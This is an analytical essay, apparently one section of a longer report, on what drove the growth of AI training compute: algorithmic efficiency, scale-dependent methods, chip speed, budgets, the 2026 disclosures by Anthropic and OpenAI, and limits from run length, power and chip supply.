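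The result depends on how much the better model is worth. If the small model already did nearly everything customers wanted, the medium one might be worth only $35 million. After the improvement, the developer would make $10 million from the medium model, less than the $27.5 million from the small one. It would therefore keep training small models, with a quarter of the compute it used before. A bank that needs a program to read the digits on cheques is in this position, because it gains little from accuracy beyond a certain point.

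The general condition takes a little calculus. Let C be the number of FLOP the developer uses, p the price of a FLOP and e the efficiency of its methods, so that the effective compute is x = e × C. If a model trained with effective compute x has a value of V(x), the profit is V(x) − p × C. The profit is highest where:

p × C = x × V′(x)

The developer's spending on compute equals about 100 times the value of having 1% more effective compute. Better methods increase effective compute, so spending rises if another 1% is worth more dollars at the larger scale than at the smaller one, and falls if it is worth fewer. If value grows as the square root of effective compute, doubling efficiency doubles the compute the developer uses. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same dollar value, compute use doesn't change.

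Scaling laws make this condition harder to meet, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Later reductions in loss therefore have to be worth more than earlier ones. That is plausible where a small reduction brings a new ability, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. Competition may have a similar effect, because once rivals can all cheaply match last year's best model, a developer has to surpass it to charge a high price.

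Better methods can also raise compute use more directly, by making larger training runs possible. Patel and Han think this, rather than the 3.7-fold saving, was the main contribution of the model recipes they tested. As networks and clusters of chips grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow to finish. Much research on model design is about removing these obstacles. An early example is residual connections, which made extra layers improve performance instead of slightly reducing it. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that they may have underestimated the transformer's benefit if the design also made it easier for developers to use more compute.

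Better data may save less compute at the frontier than in small experiments. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering might also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. According to Patel and Han, this much repetition works worse than using more text of lower average quality, though they did not test large models.

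Some gains in training efficiency shift compute use from training to running the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but these models use much more compute for each answer.

There is little direct evidence that efficiency caused the growth. Nobody has observed how much compute developers would have used if methods had not improved, and compute budgets could have risen for other reasons. But total use rose as methods became more efficient, which rules out the simple prediction that efficiency reduces it. For instance, training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and about two months later xAI released the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

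### Methods that pay off only at scale

Researchers usually express an improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10 units of compute to match what an old one achieves with 30, the gain is 3. Most studies treat the gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it depends on how much compute the developer uses.

Researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function or the method for updating the weights. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older LSTM network with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

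They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, compared how quickly the loss fell as compute increased, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29-fold |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | about 77-fold |
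| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), early transformer | about 352-fold, by extrapolation |

By contrast, as model size increased, a transformer with the original 2017 components and one with modern components improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer components gave about the same gain at every size.

Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and text also helps more at larger scales. The two rules give similar results for the small models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but diverge for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain from the switch at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying this by 352 for the transformer and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold, close to their figure of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this total. Ho and colleagues'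 figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

A developer that stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency from all these innovations, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. Only developers whose training runs were already growing could get the large savings. Some of the algorithmic progress that analysts measure therefore comes from the growth in compute.

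The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. If developers added no new methods after the mixture-of-experts transformer and only multiplied compute by 4.1 each year, their efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the gain over an LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain would stay at twofold, so measured progress would be zero.

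Scale-dependent methods can also increase the demand for compute in research. An innovation that saves a lot of compute in a large run may show little benefit in a small test, so researchers have to run large experiments to find it. Figures for final training runs don't include these experiments.

The largest numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and extended them to a level about a million times higher, where a small error in the exponent has a big effect. They also acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent far more effort on scaling transformers. Earlier work gives mixed support. Hestness and colleagues found that network design hardly changed the exponent, but for word prediction they compared only recurrent designs. A 2021 study of speech that Gundlach and colleagues cite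 found that transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs.

Scale dependence also matters less over short periods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The growth in compute inflates the estimate only slightly because just one year has passed. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress this way. If so, their recent efficiency gains are mostly real at a constant scale, while comparisons with the LSTMs of 2012 exaggerate the gains.

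### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more compute.

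The statement covers only "most" of the released models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that several versions of the smaller Opus took less.

Anthropic had a policy reason to make this claim. Since June, it had been proposing that regulators lower their compute threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish argued that the higher threshold could miss capable models. But the claim is more credible because the disclosure also gave competitors useful information, and the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

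This is the clearest recent case of a developer reaching the frontier without a record training run. It shows that one company can keep compute per model modest, at least for a while, when methods improve quickly. But it is weak evidence about total compute use. OpenAI did its largest training run, GPT-6 Astra, in the same year, and McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic may also have kept its models small to make them cheaper to run.

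Nesov guesses that Anthropic will respond to more efficient training by using more compute. If the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement by a factor of three, Anthropic could now train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. But Nesov expects a larger pretraining run, which Anthropic has delayed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times as much.

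### OpenAI's falling loss in 2026

OpenAI published its own evidence two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

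In work for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. The steeper slope could mean that methods are improving much faster than before, but larger training runs would also lower the loss. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model took.

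By a rough calculation, compute alone could account for a fall of this size. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that would lower the loss by about 17%, or 0.16 from a starting point of 0.9. METR's two rates also give a total fall of about 0.16, with 0.022 a year over the 35 months from GPT-4 to February 2026 and 0.156 a year over the seven months from then to GPT-6 Astra.

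The close match is probably luck, because the formula's exponent comes from web pages, while OpenAI measured its loss on code. The match also leaves none of the fall in loss to be explained by better methods, which surely contributed. But it shows that the total fall since 2023 is not unusually large for the growth in compute. It does not explain why so much of that fall came in 2026.

One explanation, proposed by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra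 would have been long enough for another large run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw is not certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that alternatives must improve on and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

Flaws in the measurement could also have affected the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the early part of the series but would not explain the 2026 fall. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

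If gw is right, better methods allowed OpenAI to use more compute in 2026, as Patel and Han's argument would predict. If instead methods alone had suddenly become much more efficient, the loss would have fallen quickly even in runs no larger than before. Plotting each model's training compute against its loss would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

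## Whether deep networks caused the growth, or cheaper chips and bigger budgets did

Since 2018, about a quarter of the growth in training compute has come from faster chips. The rest has come from developers using more chips and running them for longer, both of which cost money. Budgets therefore explain most of the growth in an accounting sense, but it is harder to say whether developers would have spent as much without deep networks.

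The argument that deep networks caused the growth depends on four claims:

- Before deep networks spread, training compute grew about as fast as hardware improved.
- After they spread, it grew much faster than hardware improved.
- Deep networks can turn extra compute into better results.
- No other cause explains why growth sped up when it did.

Before 2010, training compute doubled about as often as processor speed, which fits the argument, though the record contains only 19 systems. The evidence that deep networks benefit from extra compute is much stronger, because scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude. Hardware's contribution after 2010 is harder to estimate, and other causes are harder still to rule out.

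### What faster chips contributed

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Because these factors multiply, a run that uses twice as many chips for twice as long takes four times as much compute. Each doubling accounts for half of the increase, since ln 2 is half of ln 4. A factor's share of the growth is therefore the logarithm of its own growth divided by the sum of the logarithms for all three factors.

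| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 times | – | 1.294 | 100% |

The product is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly from training compute. Developers often publish only some of these details, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Chips may also have spent less time idle. Utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because it had so little data.

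The choice of models changes the shares slightly. Among the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for about 48% of the growth. If the period starts in 2017, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year.

If faster chips had been the only cause of growth, training compute would have doubled about every 24 months, a little more slowly than before 2010. Over eight years, it would have grown 16-fold, compared with about 90,000-fold at the measured rate of 4.17-fold a year.

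Faster chips can cost more, so their price matters as well as their speed. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved 1.35 times a year over the long run, and its dashboard shows 1.49 times a year since 2023. At those rates, a developer with a fixed budget would double its training compute every 21 to 28 months. Hardware therefore improved at about its old pace or slightly slower, while training compute grew far faster.

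These shares may still understate hardware's contribution. The figures start in 2018, so they exclude the earlier gain from moving neural networks to graphics chips, which made some training runs tens of times faster. Developers may also buy more chips when prices fall. But users of other methods could buy the same chips, so falling prices alone do not explain why deep networks came to use so much more compute.

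### What the largest training runs cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of training 41 frontier models. Developers can reuse their chips after a training run, so they counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear. By their formula, three months of training on a chip worth $10,000 costs about $800.

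This method gives a training cost of $40 million for GPT-4, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The lower figure is better for comparing the costs of training runs, and the higher one shows how much capital a developer or its cloud provider needs before training can begin.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the costs but gave almost the same growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to estimate, raised the growth rate to about 3. Epoch AI now estimates the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year.

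These rates offer another way to separate the effect of budgets from that of hardware. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, spending accounts for ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%, of the growth. The older estimates of 4.2 and 2.4 give 61%. Both shares are approximate because the two rates in each pair come from somewhat different models and periods, but they agree with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

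The cost of the single largest run seems to have risen more slowly. GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4. If performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.49 a year over the three and a half years between them, each dollar bought about four times as much compute, and GPT-6 Astra would have cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4, or roughly half a billion dollars. That is growth of about 2 times a year, compared with Epoch AI's 3.5. The difference is partly because compute in record-setting runs has also grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend for the top five models.

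Total company spending has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. These totals include the cost of answering users and running experiments, so they don't measure either company's spending on final training runs.

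### Whether the money followed the results

Estimates of the electrical power used by training runs suggest that budgets did not rise before growth in compute sped up around 2010, as they should have if they had caused it. Power is a rough indicator of budgets because Epoch AI attributes its long-term rise mainly to the number of chips, with power per chip increasing by only a few percent a year.

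| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early convolutional network on GPUs | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 kilowatts |
| VGG16 | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 kilowatts |
| Xception | October 2016 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 34 kilowatts |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 megawatts |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 megawatts |

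The hardware that trained each of the first two networks drew about as much power as an electric kettle, but VGG16 took about 460 times as much compute as the earlier one. Chips improved only a few-fold in the three years between them, so most of the increase must have come from running chips for longer and using them more efficiently, which a university group could afford. The power figures are rough, and two networks are too few to establish a trend, but fast growth evidently did not require large budgets at first.

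Companies began to spend heavily in late 2015, when DeepMind trained AlphaGo. By then, deep networks had taken over image and speech recognition. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, cost $12 million.

The largest budgets also came before the sales that might have justified them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only $28 million in revenue in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Investors and partners such as Microsoft, which gave OpenAI a reported $500 million in cloud credits, were paying for results they expected later. They had some reason for this, because scaling laws and GPT-3 had already shown what larger models could do.

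Since ChatGPT's release, customers have supplied much more of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, well above its spending on compute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Once such a loop is running, earlier results bring in money that helps cause later growth.

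Deep networks explain the start of the growth better than budgets do. In 2007, Google had money, chips and two trillion tokens of text, but its word-counting models did not start a race to train ever larger ones. From 2011 to 2014, researchers with deep networks and little money increased their training compute very quickly. They could not have kept this up for long with only a few graphics cards, so growth beyond what small groups could afford needed both deep networks and large budgets.

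Investors can also respond to hopes or to competitors instead of results. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If demand falls short, mistaken expectations will have caused some of today's growth in compute.

### Unused compute, new data and biased samples

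Epoch AI has suggested that machine learning had a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. When developers found that deep networks improved with scale, they could grow their training runs quickly by using more of that computing power. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the low power draw of early networks and the slowdown around 2018.

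Unused compute explains why growth could be so fast, but not why researchers began to use it. Spare machines existed before 2010 too, as the 2007 word-counting models show. Unused compute is therefore best treated as part of the case for deep networks, which gave researchers a reason to use the machines.

Limits on supply and money could explain the slower growth among very large models from 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including tight budgets, the difficulty of building large clusters and a global chip shortage. In 2021, graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price. Under any of these limits, developers might have wanted more compute than they could get.

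Compute also grew quickly at several companies, so one firm's unusual budget is unlikely to explain the growth. Epoch AI estimates that compute for top models grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI from 2017 to 2024, fivefold at Google DeepMind from 2012, and sevenfold at Meta from 2015. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimates have wide uncertainty intervals and rivals may have matched each other's spending.

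New data are a more serious rival explanation because they arrived at the right time. But better ways to train deep networks and graphics chips that were easier to program arrived in the same few years, so timing alone cannot separate the causes.

Large datasets do not always lead to high demand for compute, as with Google's word-counting models. AlphaGo Zero needed no existing dataset because it generated its own data. Web text was essential for language models, but it added to the growth in compute demand only when combined with large networks.

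The data may also exaggerate growth in the field as a whole. Analysts select influential models, which would bias the trend upward if influence came to depend on compute after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues also excluded 5 of their 123 systems for using unusually little compute, but excluding so few could not have produced growth of about a million-fold in ten years.

Chip sales provide a check that does not depend on which models analysts select. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These chips are also used to answer users' questions and run recommendation systems, so sales do not show exactly how fast training compute has grown, but they do confirm that demand for AI computing has grown much faster than chips have improved.

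### Growth in different fields

If deep networks caused the growth, training compute should have risen quickly in every field they took over. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends by field for 2009 to 2022. The growth rates in the third column follow from their doubling times.

| Field | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 4.0 times | 6.0 months | 5.1–7.4 |
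| Language | 36 | 5.7 times | 4.8 months | 4.1–6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 6.3 times | 4.5 months | no clear trend |
| Other, including speech and robotics | 19 | 3.4 times | 6.8 months | 5.8–8.2 |

Training compute grew at similar rates in vision, language and the mixed group of smaller fields, even though vision and language use different data and, for most of this period, used different kinds of network.

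The data for games show no consistent trend. The 95% range includes both a doubling time of 35.5 months and a negative one, which would mean compute was shrinking. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that there may be too few systems, that each game may need a different amount of compute, or that researchers may not have pursued games as steadily as vision and language. For example, a team that has beaten the world champion at Go has little reason to train a program ten times larger for the same game.

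Deep networks would produce similar growth across fields, but cheaper chips and larger budgets would also have affected every field. A better comparison would be a field that had money, data and access to the same chips, but in which deep networks did not become the dominant method.

### Tables of data

Tabular data come closest to providing that comparison. A bank's loan records, for example, have one row per customer and columns for income, age and past payments. Banks, insurers and online shops have plenty of this data and can afford a lot of computing. But *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) cites several studies from 2022 in which combinations of decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, did better than deep networks on most tabular problems.

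These methods need little arithmetic. Suppose a program builds 1,000 trees, each with six levels of questions, from a table with a million rows and 50 columns. To choose the questions at each level, it goes through the table's 50 million values about once:

1,000 × 6 × 50 million = 3 × 10¹¹ steps

Even at a few operations per step, that is about a millionth of AlexNet's training compute. The program could build more trees, but they would eventually add little accuracy. In tabular data, cheap chips and rich companies did not by themselves lead to enormous training runs.

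The comparison is imperfect because nobody seems to have published a long-term trend in compute for tree-based methods, and trees do not suit graphics chips as well as neural networks do. Tables may also contain less to learn than text or images, in which case the data, as well as the method, kept compute low.

Developers now pretrain neural networks on a huge variety of tables so that the networks can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) presents one of the leading models. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that several such models trained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows. The paper still uses CatBoost as a strong baseline, partly because CatBoost works well without tuning.

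The same paper's own networks, which have 12.5 million parameters, were trained on 6.4 billion rows. If each row takes as much computation as one token, training took 6 × 12.5 million × 6.4 billion, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is roughly as much as AlexNet took and more than a million times as much as the trees in the example. The two totals are for different jobs, because the tree program fits only one table, while a pretrained network can work on many. Still, researchers' adoption of neural networks is now raising training compute in a field where it had stayed low.

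### A poker program without a neural network

Libratus raises the opposite problem, because it used a lot of compute without a deep network. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the program, which beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017. It played simulated hands against itself, recorded how much better each alternative choice would have done, and made the better choices more often. It stored the results in tables instead of a neural network.

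Sevilla and colleagues list Libratus, the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five and the image generator DALL-E among the systems that could reasonably be classed as either ordinary or very large models. Libratus was not a deep network, so it is a counterexample to any claim that only deep networks can use large amounts of compute.

The weaker claim that only deep networks have produced sustained growth in compute across many fields still holds. The method behind Libratus needs a game with exact rules and a clear winner, so developers could not simply enlarge the program to make it translate text or recognise faces. Compute use in poker programs does not show steady growth either. Sevilla and colleagues excluded at least one other poker program as an outlier because it used so little compute. By contrast, after a very large deep network succeeds, other developers can apply the same design to new tasks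 and train a larger version.

### Forecasts that growth would soon stop

Observers began to predict an end to the growth soon after OpenAI's analysis in 2018. *On AI and Compute* describes two of them, Carey and Ben Garfinkel, who both thought the pace was unsustainable. Garfinkel also argued that if huge increases in compute had driven recent progress, people should reconsider how much progress to expect from further increases.

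Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) concluded in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that deep learning would soon meet computational limits in a range of applications. They wrote that, on then-current trajectories, these limits would make important benchmark milestones impossible to reach. They expected researchers to turn to more efficient methods or abandon deep learning. Methods became much more efficient, but the largest training run also grew about 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, and deep networks remain dominant.

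In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP cost about $450 on Google's chips, so training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed. They then extended OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, and found that by June 2026 one training run would cost more than the annual output of the United States. If the price of computation halved every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

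Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the 3.4-month trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. Had it continued, the largest run of September 2026 would have taken about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 9,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They also expected progress to depend less on adding compute, but compute growth of four to five times a year remained affordable for much longer. Chip prices helped too. Lohn and Musser had found almost no improvement in computation per dollar since 2017, apart from the use of less precise numbers, whereas performance per dollar has grown by about half each year since 2023.

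CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Companies have since increased their spending on compute many times over.

The arithmetic behind these forecasts still applies if costs grow more slowly. If the largest run cost half a billion dollars in 2026 and costs grew 3.5-fold each year, a single run would cost as much as a year of US output in about nine years. The growth must slow before then unless the economy grows far faster.

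### Limits on run length, power and chips

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but there is a limit to how long a run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the run to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of t years has an effective compute proportional to:

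t × g^(−t)

This is highest when the training length t is 1 / ln g, where g is the combined yearly improvement in methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. It estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

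If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.17 times a year to about 2.7. But the limit on run length may not be close for every developer. At plausible chip speeds, GPT-6 Astra would have needed only two to four months on 100,000 GPUs. Competition can also make shorter runs more attractive than the formula implies, because a developer may lose customers while it trains for nine months. Developers can also use more chips instead of more time.

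Training runs that use more chips need more power. The estimated power draw rose from 19 megawatts for GPT-4 to 110 megawatts for Grok 3 in 23 months, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a run would draw a gigawatt by mid-2027. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues' *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected from the historical trend that AI supercomputers would need gigawatt-scale power by 2029. The largest data centres were already approaching a gigawatt in November 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that companies can build one of that size in about two years. Developers have therefore had to plan well ahead for power, but the need for it has not stopped the growth so far.

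Chip supply may be a tighter limit. In 2025, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training also competes for chips with serving users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts at much higher prices.

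OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips, about 15–20% at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If their computing power grows fourfold each year and the world's grows threefold, a joint share of 20% would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could not grow much faster than the total supply. To keep growing fourfold each year, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.
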